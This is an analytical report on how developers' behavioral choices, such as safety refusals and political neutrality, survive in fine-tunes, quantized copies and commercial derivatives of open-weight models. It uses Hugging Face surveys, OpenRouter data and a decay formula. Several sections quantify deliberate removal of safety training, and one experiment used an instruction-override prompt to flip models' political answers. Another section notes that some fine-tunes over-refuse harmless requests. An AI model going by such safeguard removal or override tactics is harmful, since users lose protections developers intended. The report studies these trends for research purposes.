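Perplexity, an American AI search company, removed the behavior from R1 itself. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics, put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model on these. It released the retrained model with open weights as R1 1776 and reported that it reasoned as well as the original.

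Naseh and colleagues ran R1 1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found no refusals or stock answers. The behavior DeepSeek chose was gone from this derivative, though it remained in every unmodified copy of R1.

The retrained model, R1 1776, did not necessarily give more accurate answers than the original R1. The original could often answer the same questions properly when Naseh and colleagues got it to reason first, so it had kept much of the relevant knowledge. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answers more accurate than R1 1776's 58 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5 percent of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

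## Surveys of model repositories: what derivatives keep and what they remove

Perplexity's R1 1776 is one of hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Public repositories list enough of them to show what people usually do with a released model. Most people want the model to run on smaller hardware or do a particular job, and a few percent try to remove its safety training. That share has probably grown since late 2025, when a new tool made removal much easier. Repository records are better evidence of what people did to a model than of how the result behaves, and they miss most of what companies do in private.

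### How researchers reconstruct family trees

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Hugging Face Hub. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. About half of those models have fewer than 200 downloads.

Uploaders can tag a derivative with its parent and its type. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these tags for 1.86 million models and linked each child to its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 derivatives over five generations. The original has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Quantized copies rarely have descendants in other trees either, so lineages grow mainly through fine-tunes.

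The whole dataset contains 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. Laufer and colleagues also count 40,922 chains of two such links. Each chain ends in a different model, because they left out merges and a fine-tune has only one parent, so about 21 percent of fine-tunes descend from another fine-tune. Based on a count of three-link chains, about 6 percent are at least three steps from the original. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but most derivatives are only one or two labeled steps from the original.

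The first fine-tune in a model family may be the developer's own. If a developer lists its chat model as a fine-tune of its base model, an outsider's fine-tune of the chat model is in the second generation. An outsider who starts from the base model gets none of the developer's post-training, so the resulting model never had the developer's neutrality, but the surveys still count it as a derivative.

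In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for license and for method of modification were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which lists technical settings such as the number of layers. This raised the number of chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 57 percent. The predictions will contain errors, but they suggest that the visible labels substantially undercount fine-tunes.

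Researchers can also compare models' weights instead of relying on labels. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that infers which of two related models came first by comparing them with other members of the family. In a test on three families in which every model had been compressed, it identified all three originals and the direction of all 37 parent-child links. The method can usually trace a merge to the family's original model, but not to the specific models that were merged. It could expose a derivative whose uploader didn't list its parent, as long as the weights are public.

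### How many derivatives there are

Alibaba's Qwen models are now by far the most common starting point for language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's Llama models peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. Alibaba's behavioral choices therefore have many more chances than Meta's to pass into new derivatives.

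The total number of Qwen derivatives is uncertain. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in the same month that there were more than 300,000.

| Source of the count | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, stricter count | March 2026 | more than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, every model with a Qwen tag | March 2026 | more than 200,000 |
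| Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, quoted by Fortune | August 2026 | more than 300,000 |

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a derivative. Alibaba may also include models on other sites. Lambert and Brand use the narrowest definition, excluding copies merely repackaged for personal computers and any model with five or fewer downloads. Their 69 percent therefore describes mostly fine-tunes and adapters, the derivatives most likely to have lost a developer's choice.

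The August report also counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models. A hospital that fine-tunes one of Unsloth's versions of Qwen might name Unsloth as the parent, and a simple count would then leave the hospital's model out of Alibaba's total.

### Quantized copies and fine-tunes

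A quantized (compressed) copy of a neutral model should still be neutral, because nobody has trained it to behave differently. Compression changes the weights slightly and can damage a model when severe, but trained behavior seems to survive the usual amounts. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 models whose safety training someone had tried to remove and found no systematic relationship between compression and compliance with unsafe requests. The second most compliant model was a 5-bit copy, which stores each weight in about a third of the usual space. If compression preserves an outsider's changes, it probably preserves most of the developer's choices too.

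Quantized copies are becoming a larger share of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed five years of the Hub's download records, counting at most one download per user per day. Annotators labeled the 2,875 models that had reached the top 200 in any week. Quantized models' share of this group's downloads rose from 1.1 percent in 2023 to 3.8 percent in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025. The share for models made with LoRA and similar cheap fine-tuning methods rose from 6.1 percent in 2023 to 8.8 percent in 2025. The two categories can overlap, and both include image and speech models, so neither share is specific to language models.

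In Sokhansanj's collection of safety-modified models, quantized copies made up 47.5 percent of the repositories but only 10.1 percent of the downloads. Several accounts may each upload a compressed copy of the same model, and most of those copies attract few users. A survey that counts repositories will therefore make quantized copies look more important than one that counts downloads.

Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues labeled account for 49.6 percent of downloads. (Hugging Face's report gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently because it misread the paper.) Three organizations that specialize in repackaging other people's models received more than 22 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Many people therefore get a developer's model through an intermediary and have to trust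 that the intermediary changed only the format.

Fine-tunes are harder to judge, because the label doesn't show what the training taught the model. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, more often only English, and that their model cards are on average about half as long as their parents'. Licenses often change too. None of these differences measures behavior, and the shorter model cards make it harder for users to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

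In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ran publicly available fine-tunes through 15 benchmarks and compared them with the original developers' chat models. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model.

That average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. One of the eight models is Meta's base model, which never had the chat model's safety training, and someone deliberately removed refusals from another. The other six lost 3.3 points on average. One lost 14 points, four lost between 1 and 6, and one gained 6. In a smaller group related to Qwen3-1.7B, average safety did not fall, and the main problem was that models refused more harmless requests.

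The deliberately modified Llama scored only 1.9 points lower on safety, a smaller loss than four of the six ordinary fine-tunes had, so its label was a poor guide to its score on a broad safety test. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented, varied models, so the averages don't describe the Hub as a whole. But the uneven results fit those of the *SafeTune* experiments. Most fine-tunes probably keep some of the developer's safety behavior, though the amount varies.

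### Deliberate removal of safety training

Safety training is the easiest behavioral choice for researchers to count removals of, because people who remove it usually advertise the fact. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched the Hub for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 models from which someone had removed the safety behavior, 8,164 repackaged copies of those models, and 547 merges.

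People uploaded about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over those later months, the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Computing was already cheap, as the price of a small fine-tune shows, so the tool mostly saved expertise and labor. This is the most direct evidence so far that people change developers' choices more often when doing so takes less expertise and labor.

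The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held over the full four and a half months, people made about 183 originals a month with the tool and 155 without it, and 155 is still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, because 21 percent of all originals had no information about how their makers had modified them. New base models and the Hub's general growth may have contributed too.

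The timing still suggests that the tool was the main cause. In its first month, it accounted for 132 of about 238 new originals. The other 106 or so slightly exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the tool seems to have added to production instead of just replacing older methods. Sokhansanj's data, which end in September 2025, also show that growth was slowing before the tool arrived, which Sokhansanj links to fewer notable new base models.

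Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. The modified models complied, at least partly, with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified ones. GPT-5's judgments of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own on 299 of 300 sampled answers.

The study compared two groups of models rather than testing each model before and after modification. DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight student, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers, complied with 39 percent of the requests, while the other four unmodified models averaged about 14 percent. Some of the original Qwen model's caution may have disappeared during distillation, just as most of R1's political avoidance did not pass to its students.

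Even the modified models failed to comply with one request in five. Their compliance rose least on requests for biased content, perhaps because the people who modify models are mainly trying to remove other kinds of refusal. Modifying a model can apparently remove much of one behavioral choice while leaving more of another. Removing refusals might leave political neutrality largely intact, though Sokhansanj did not test this.

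### Why the counts differ

Researchers who count models with their safeguards removed use different definitions and search methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from 1,218 known examples and follows the links between models and training datasets to find others. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports how many models the Hub lists under one method of removal.

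| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories found by keyword, including quantized copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Originals | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| NPR | Models listed under one method of removal | more than 6,000 |

The first count is the broadest. It includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with more than 19 million downloads that never had moderation to remove, so the total doesn't measure how often someone removed a developer's choice. The method is accurate at identifying models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of their models and confirmed that all of them lacked safeguards.

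Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which could bring in models whose makers were mainly interested in fiction. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its search results and discarded 30 percent of them, but did not check how often GPT-5 was wrong. The count that NPR reports, from May 2026, is up from about 600 in 2024, which suggests rapid growth even though the count covers only one method.

All these numbers are small compared with the whole Hub. When Lin and colleagues did their study, the site had more than 700,000 models, so their 11,598 made up less than 2 percent. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were about 0.4 percent of more than 2 million models. Many models on the Hub don't generate text, but 8,608 would still be less than 3 percent of the 317,133 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied.

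Safety-removed models may make up a larger share of new derivatives in a popular family such as Qwen. At the peak in early 2026, uploads of safety-removed models and their copies ran at 879 to 1,077 a month. In recent quarters, 43 to 51 percent of these uploads derived from Chinese models, and about 80 percent of those came from Qwen, which implies 300 to 440 Qwen-based uploads a month. Hugging Face's August report put new Qwen derivatives of every kind at 180 to 210 a day, or about 5,400 to 6,300 a month. Safety-removed versions would then be about 5 to 8 percent of the total. This is a rough estimate, because it combines peak months with a seven-month average and the two sources define derivatives differently.

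None of these surveys counts models modified to be politically partisan. An uploader who removes a model's refusals has a reason to say so in its name, because some users search for such models. A campaign group has less reason to label its model as biased, so the model could be listed on the Hub as an ordinary fine-tune, and researchers would have to test it to detect the bias.

### How copies outlast the original

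A modified model becomes hard to remove once other people have repackaged it. Each copy is in a different account, and often in a different format. If the Hub deletes the original, the copies still work because each contains a full set of weights. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread from the Hub to other hosting sites.

The people who repackage models are mostly different from the people who modify them. Only 24 percent of the accounts that produced originals also published repackaged copies, so suspending the account behind an original usually leaves its copies available. Some repackagers take requests from users, so a popular model can gain new copies without any effort by its creator.

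The number of copies per original varied widely around the average of 2.4. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. Deleting an original with no public copies removes it from the internet, but people who have downloaded it can keep using it or upload it again.

Repackaging is also more concentrated than modification. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged copies, while 61 percent of the accounts that made originals published only one. One of the three repackagers, with 936 copies, disappeared from the Hub after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models survive elsewhere, but losing such an account still removes far more files from the Hub than deleting a typical original would.

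The same process helps developers' choices last. Repackagers also convert ordinary models, and safety-removed models made up only 6 percent of the output of one of the three largest repackagers. If a developer withdrew a neutral model from the Hub, other people's quantized copies would still be available, and they would probably still be neutral.

### Commercial derivatives

Companies can build products on open-weight models without publishing their modified versions. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2. Cursor's launch post called the model "frontier-level" for coding but did not name the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

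Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After outsiders reported the connection, Moonshot confirmed it in a post quoted by Willison (2026) and said Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership. Rush later explained in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on data that emphasized code, then applied large-scale RL in a setting that closely imitates Cursor's product.

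This is far more training than most derivatives on the Hub receive, and its purpose was to make Kimi better at programming. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) measures success with software-engineering tests, which can't show whether Composer 2 still answers questions about Chinese politics, or any other contested subject, the way Kimi does. Few programmers will ask it such questions, so a change could go unnoticed for a long time.

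Other companies have named the models they started from, as Perplexity did with R1 1776 and Noeri did with its version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Much like the hospital, Noeri's customers are paying for better results at work and may never check what else has changed.

Commercial and hobbyist derivatives also overlap. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to AI models and paid an independent developer to make a version of a Mistral model without the usual refusals. Anyone can now download the modified model, and other people have posted 73 repackaged copies of it on the Hub.

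Researchers know about these derivatives because someone announced or published them. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and never use the public version again. If it retrained a neutral model to take sides and served it to a million customers without announcing the change, the Hub might record only a single download of the original.

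## Usage records: how long models stay in use

A behavioral choice can end without retraining when people move to another model. Scientists' heavy use of a typical 2023 model lasted about two years. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models, about 5 percent of the accounts that try a model still use it in the twelfth week. But customers stay with a developer much longer than with any one of its models, so the neutrality of a model's successor can matter more than the model's own.

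### Scientists' use of older models

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models released from 2019 to 2023 through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. A citation counts as use only if the model helped produce the paper's results, for example by classifying documents. Background mentions and help with writing don't count. About 22,500 of the papers used one of the models in this sense.

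Let $u(\tau)$ be the number of papers that use a model at age $\tau$. The time to peak is the age at which $u$ is highest, and the model's lifespan is the length of the period around that peak during which $u$ stays at or above half its highest value. For example, if 100 papers use a model in its peak year, and at least 50 a year use it only between the ages of one and four, its lifespan is three years. This is shorter than the lifespan of a behavioral choice, because it leaves out the early and late periods when fewer people use the model.

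Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović scales each model's counts to make its best year equal 1 and fits a curve of the form $\beta_0 + \beta_1\tau + \beta_2\tau^2$. Fitting the same kind of curve to all the models from one release year gives the ages at peak in the table below. The curves also imply rough lifespans. At a distance of $d$ years from the peak, use is lower by $|\beta_2|d^2$. If the curve peaks at 1, use therefore stays above half for

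$$\ell = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{|\beta_2|}}$$

For 2019 models, $\beta_2$ is $-0.06$, which gives about 5.8 years.

| Release year | Age at peak (years) | Date of peak | Implied lifespan (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | early 2023 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | mid-2023 | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | late 2023 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | early 2024 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | mid-2024 | 2.1 |

Across the individual models, each later release year went with a 27 percent shorter time to peak and a 23 percent shorter lifespan.

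Some of this shortening may come from how the study selects models. The data end in 2025, and Trišović leaves out models whose use was still rising, since their peak isn't yet known. The study can therefore include a 2019 model that peaked in its fifth year, but not a 2023 model on the same path, whose fifth year comes after the data end. As a result, the later groups overrepresent models that peaked early, which would make the time to peak seem to shrink even if it hadn't changed.

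Only three models counted as still rising, so leaving them out can't explain most of the result. A bigger problem is that the 2023 models have only three years of data. A curve with three coefficients passes exactly through any three points, so a slightly weaker 2025 is enough to make a model look as if it has peaked. When Trišović kept only models that were at least four years old, the time to peak shortened by 18 percent a year instead of 27. Trišović argues that the trend would have disappeared altogether if it were purely an artifact, which is fair, but 18 percent is the safer figure.

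Another possible explanation is that a single wave of new models displaced the older ones. All five groups in the table peaked within about 18 months of one another, soon after ChatGPT made a new kind of model popular. If one wave had displaced them all at once, the age at peak would have fallen by exactly one year for each later release year. It fell by 2.5 years over four release years, so one wave could account for much of the trend. In that case, there is less reason to expect lifespans to keep shrinking at the same rate. Trişović's data can't separate the two explanations, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

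How long models stay in use may also differ between science and industry. A paper can appear a year or more after the work it describes, which makes a model's use seem to peak later than it did. Researchers often stop citing a model once it has become a standard tool, so citation counts may understate how widely old models are used. In industry, a start-up can switch models as soon as a cheaper one passes its tests, while a hospital that has spent months checking a model on medical notes may prefer to keep it.

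The study provides little evidence about closed models. It found no clear difference between open and closed models in how fast lifespans shrank, but only 2 of the 49 models in that comparison were closed.

### How long people keep fine-tuning a model

A model can also remain in use as a starting point for others. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted a formula that was developed to predict how many citations a scientific paper will receive. It gives the total number of fine-tunes $c$ that a base model has after $t$ months:

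$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ grows. The fitness $\lambda$ sets the final number of fine-tunes, $e^{\lambda} - 1$, so a model with $\lambda = 7$ ends up with about 1,096.

The immediacy $\mu$ sets how soon fine-tunes arrive. If $\mu = \ln 6$ and $\sigma = 1$, this model has 32 fine-tunes after six months, 198 after a year and 613 after two years. Raising $\mu$ to $\ln 12$ doubles the time it takes to reach each of these counts, so a higher immediacy, despite its name, means a slower start.

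The longevity $\sigma$ determines how spread out the growth is over time. With $\mu$ back at $\ln 6$, lowering $\sigma$ to 0.5 gives a total of 613 fine-tunes after one year, and people make almost no new ones after the second year. Raising $\sigma$ to 2 gives only about 85 after one year, but people keep making new ones for much longer.

The formula describes past growth better than it predicts future growth. The fit failed for 10 of the 50 most fine-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All ten were recent releases at the time, the kind of model for which a forecast would be most useful. Some of the other fits are hard to believe. For example, the estimate of $\lambda = 21.2$ for Qwen1.5-0.5B implies that it will eventually have about 1.7 billion fine-tunes. Until a model's growth slows, the data contain little information about where it will stop.

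Downloads are even harder to predict. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, which is about 100 for every registered user Hugging Face had in 2025. They acknowledge that the formula fits downloads poorly, partly because their records for most models begin long after release.

Their counts of existing fine-tunes are more useful. Of 4,121 base models, 52 (1.26 percent) account for 80 percent of all fine-tunes. Most developers' models therefore have few fine-tunes that could preserve their behavioral choices, however firmly training has fixed them. A neutral model could pass its neutrality to thousands of later models if it were in the leading group, but otherwise might have almost no influence on them. The leaders can also change quickly, as when Qwen overtook Llama.

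### Users leave models sooner than developers

OpenRouter's records measure use directly. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used them in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* to track accounts after they first tried a model. In the twelfth week, 5.4 percent of a closed model's new accounts were still using it, compared with 4.8 percent for an open model. The figures combine more than 18 million first uses between January 2024 and January 2026.

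Openness may still matter despite the small difference. Someone who likes an open model on OpenRouter can download it and run it elsewhere, and then looks like a lost user. Many users were also only experimenting. The average account used more than five models, and a person who tries five and settles on one counts as a loss for the other four.

Users stayed with developers longer than with individual models. For the five large developers that Borri and colleagues compared, between 6 and 13 percent of new accounts were still using one of the developer's models in the twelfth week. Anthropic had the highest share, at 12.8 percent, and Meta had the lowest. The difference between developers and models is clearer among the most used of each. The table shows the percentage of the ten most-used models and of the ten most-used developers that were still in the top ten after 12 weeks.

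| Measure of use | Models still in the top ten (%) | Developers still in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 90 |
| Tokens | 35 | 85 |
| Spending | 35 | 80 |

Whether ranked by tokens or by spending, about two thirds of the leading models dropped out of the top ten within three months, but most of their developers stayed. A developer that trains each new model to be neutral can therefore keep neutral models in use long after customers have abandoned the first one. If it starts training new models differently, its earlier choice could fall out of use within months, even though nobody has altered the old model.

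Some customers stay with a single model. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that about 40 percent of the accounts that started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. The figure was similar for accounts that started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025. These results are compatible with the 5 percent average because these groups were unusually loyal and an account is more likely to be active at some point in a month than in a particular week.

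The study suggests that these early customers found the first model that could do a job they needed, then built their systems around it. That would explain why later customers, who arrived when rivals could do the same job, left sooner. Some of DeepSeek's users left and came back, apparently after trying the alternatives. A business that has built its product around a neutral model could likewise keep using it well after most people have switched to other models.

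OpenRouter is an unusual part of the market and handles roughly 2 percent of the world's language model use. Many of its customers are software developers, and switching models there takes little effort. By late 2025, programming made up more than half of its tokens, so a model can have a large share of use on OpenRouter while rarely answering a political question.

### Retirement of closed models

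Customers of a closed model have to stop using it when its owner withdraws it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both retired many models, according to vale.rocks' *AI Model History Is Being Lost*, and OpenAI publishes a list of past and planned retirements. The post argues that companies keep older models running mainly to avoid disrupting customers, not to preserve the models. That reason weakens as customers switch to other models.

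Retiring a model ends its neutrality for every customer at once, but it also pushes them toward a successor that may follow the same rule. Owners can also change a model's behavior without retiring it. Trišović points out that companies can alter closed models through silent updates, and a customer might then lose the neutrality without notice while the model's name stays the same. An owner can't retire or silently update someone's downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

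### What outlasts a model

Even people who run their own copies of a model often stop using them. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describe communities on Hugging Face as nomadic because users move on whenever a newer model beats the one they have.

Some of what these users build lasts longer. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members put much of their effort into things that work with many models, such as llama.cpp (a program for running them), shared file formats and evaluation methods. When changes to one format kept breaking people's set-ups, members backed a more stable replacement.

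A training method can also outlast the model it was first used on. One member released a fine-tuned model and described how to make it, but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power and used the same method on models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights.

A set of neutral training examples could last in the same way. A hospital that keeps its political examples and test questions can reuse them each time it adopts a new base model, whether or not that model's developer cares about neutrality. The campaign group can do the same with its partisan examples. Cheap fine-tuning makes this reuse easier, and with reuse the behavior depends less on how long any one model stays in use.

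*AI's Never Just One Thing*, an article on the costs of AI hosted by Hugging Face, lists several old models that are still among the site's most downloaded. They include OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text, and versions of BERT, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks. Wav2vec and OpenAI's Whisper, both used for speech, are also on the list. Whisper dates from 2022, and the others are older.

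These models do narrow jobs inside larger systems, and a newer model may not be enough of an improvement to justify the work of replacing them. They don't converse, so political neutrality doesn't apply to them. A chat model could stay in use as long if a hospital built it into its records system and it kept working well. It might stay politically neutral for years, but the staff would rarely ask it anything political.

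## A forecast of how long a behavioral choice lasts

A behavioral choice in a typical open-weight model released in 2026 will probably lose half its influence within one to two and a half years of release, mainly because people move to newer models. Retraining by outsiders shortens that time by weeks or months. The developer can keep the choice in use much longer by training it into each new model. These estimates come from a simple formula with three inputs, one of which nobody has measured.

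### The formula

The formula is this report's own illustration, not an established model:

$$I(t) = U(t)\,\left[1 - m(1-r)\right]$$

$U(t)$ is how much people use the model and its copies and derivatives at age $t$, as a fraction of peak use. $m$ is the share of that use on copies that someone has trained further, and $r$ is the share of the choice that survives in those copies. Quantized copies count as unchanged. The result, $I(t)$, is the choice's remaining influence. It is 1 when use is at its peak and every copy still shows the choice.

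Suppose use of the neutral model has fallen to half its peak, and a fifth of the remaining use is of retrained copies that have kept half of their neutrality. Retraining has then removed a tenth of the remaining 0.5, so the model's influence is 0.45.

| Case | $U$ | $m$ | $r$ | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Three times as much retraining | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
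| Half as much use | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

Tripling the amount of retraining reduces the choice's influence by less than a quarter, while halving use reduces it by half. Even if someone retrained every copy, the influence would fall only to 0.25, because half of the neutrality survives retraining. Replacing the model could reduce the influence to zero.

The order reverses when retraining is already common and destructive. Tripling $m$ reduces the influence more than halving $U$ does if $m(1-r)$ is above 0.2, because $1 - 3m(1-r)$ is then less than half of $1 - m(1-r)$. The tripled $m$ can't exceed 1, so $m$ must start between 0.2 and 0.33. For example, with $U$ at 0.5, $m$ at 0.3 and $r$ at 0.2, the influence starts at 0.38. Tripling $m$ reduces it to 0.14, and halving $U$ reduces it to 0.19.

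Retraining also matters more early on. In the starting case it removes 10 percent of the influence, so replacement has removed more only once use has fallen more than 10 percent below its peak. On the curve for scientists' use of 2023 models, use falls that far about six months after the peak.

### Measured inputs and guesses

Of the three inputs, $U$ has the best evidence, though sources differ on how quickly people stop using a model. Scientific papers and OpenRouter's accounts show people leaving models quickly, while records of what people install or build into products show some models staying in use much longer.

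For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year to find publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running open models. They recorded 26,087 model names. The median name appeared on 18 days, but Llama 3 and Mistral each appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. This is stronger evidence that old models remain available than that people use them, because an installed model may get few questions.

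For each of five security flaws, fewer than 3 percent of the addresses with an outdated version of Ollama had upgraded by the end of the scans. The outdated share still fell for four of the flaws, mostly because old installations disappeared and new ones started with newer software. If the same is true of models, use of the neutral model will decline mainly because new users choose something else.

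Companies that buy access to open-weight models are slow to switch too. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests sent through AI Ping, a service that routes them to different hosts. In late 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together still received more requests than the newer V3.2. They suggest this may be because companies keep a model that has already passed their tests.

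Nobody has measured $m$, because much private retraining leaves no public record. The value of 0.2 is a guess, probably too high for most closed models and too low for a few open models that many companies build on.

Experiments have measured $r$, but mostly in small models and for a few kinds of behavior. In practice it is also an average over very different kinds of retraining. If campaign groups account for a tenth of the retrained use and leave 5 percent of the neutrality, while hospitals account for the rest and leave 90 percent, then

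$$r = 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.815$$

With that value, the starting case gives 0.48 instead of 0.45. An $r$ of 0.5 is therefore pessimistic unless deliberate overwriting is common or ordinary fine-tuning damages neutrality more than it usually damages refusals.

### Extrapolating the decline in lifespans

Trišović found that the period of heavy scientific use was 23 percent shorter for each later release year. If that rate continued, the lifespan of 2026 models would be $0.77^3$, or about 46 percent, of the lifespan of 2023 models. If the 2023 lifespan is 2.1 years, the 2026 lifespan would be just under one year.

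The confidence interval for the annual decline, about 20 to 24 percent, gives a range of 43 to 51 percent. That range is too narrow to use as a forecast because it assumes the trend continued after 2023, the last release year in the data. At the same rate, the lifespan would be about four months by 2030, which is less time than many studies take to complete and publish, so the decline in science has to slow before then.

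The decline may have slowed already. The first wave of chatbots seems to have displaced several years' models at once, judging by the dates of those models' peaks. If so, part of the decline was a one-time event. The hospital also needs months to check a new model on its medical notes, however often developers release one.

Users may have less to gain from switching, too. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that reached about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The newer one, released eight months later, did so at roughly a third of the cost. Savings of that size are a strong reason to switch, but Epoch AI expects they might shrink, because very small models may never become good at complex tasks and heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

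The next table applies three assumptions to a model released in 2026. The middle row uses Trišović's lower estimate of how fast the time to peak is falling, 18 percent a year, and assumes that the decline in lifespans is smaller by the same proportion, about 15 percent a year.

| Assumption about the trend after 2023 | Months from release to peak use | Months from release until use falls to half its peak |
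|---|---|---|
| No further decline | 18 | 31 |
| Slower decline | 10 | 18 |
| Decline at the full rate | 7 | 13 |

The middle row is the best single guess. Retraining changes these dates only modestly. On the slowest of the three curves, retraining at the starting values of $m$ and $r$ makes influence fall to half about three weeks earlier. Tripling $m$ makes this happen about three months earlier.

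The curves are less useful after that because they reach zero soon after use has halved, whereas Llama 3 and Mistral show that a popular model can keep some users for much longer. A choice can therefore lose most of its influence within two years and still show in some copies a decade later.

### Refusals, political stance, tone and values from pretraining

How much of a behavioral choice survives depends on what the choice is and on whether the person retraining the model wants to remove it. The percentages below are rough values of $r$ converted from earlier experimental results. The results come from different models and tests, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

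| Kind of choice | Survival when someone tries to remove it | Survival through other training | Inheritance by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | About 25% | 83 to 96% in one experiment | Almost none without examples, strong with a few dozen |
| Political stance | Close to 0 after SFT | Not measured | 2 to 9% of a leaning through unrelated tasks |
| Tone | Probably low | Probably low | Probably strong |
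| Values from pretraining text | Not measured | About 60% in one experiment | Not measured |

More people try to remove refusals than any other behavior. The 25 percent is modified models' refusal rate on unsafe requests in Sokhansanj's survey, divided by the rate for unmodified models. The range for other training comes from Bach and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmless examples, and the lower figure is for the examples that changed the weights most.

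Fewer people have a reason to change a model's political stance, but those who do can succeed with ordinary SFT, and a prompt alone may be enough. Liu and colleagues told their models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Models that had gone through two stages of balanced training switched 58 percent of the answers that had matched the party they slightly favored. Models trained to be Republican in both stages switched 2 percent, and those trained to be Democratic switched 14 percent. A prompt may therefore push a balanced model to one side more easily than it pushes a partisan model to the opposite side.

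Little research has directly tested how long a developer's choice of tone lasts. Every training example has a tone, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on terse medical notes also teaches it to be terse, even if the hospital doesn't intend to. For the same reason, tone should pass more readily to student models, and imitation models do tend to pick up their teacher's style. A developer's choice of tone may therefore disappear quickly from derivatives but spread widely through distillation.

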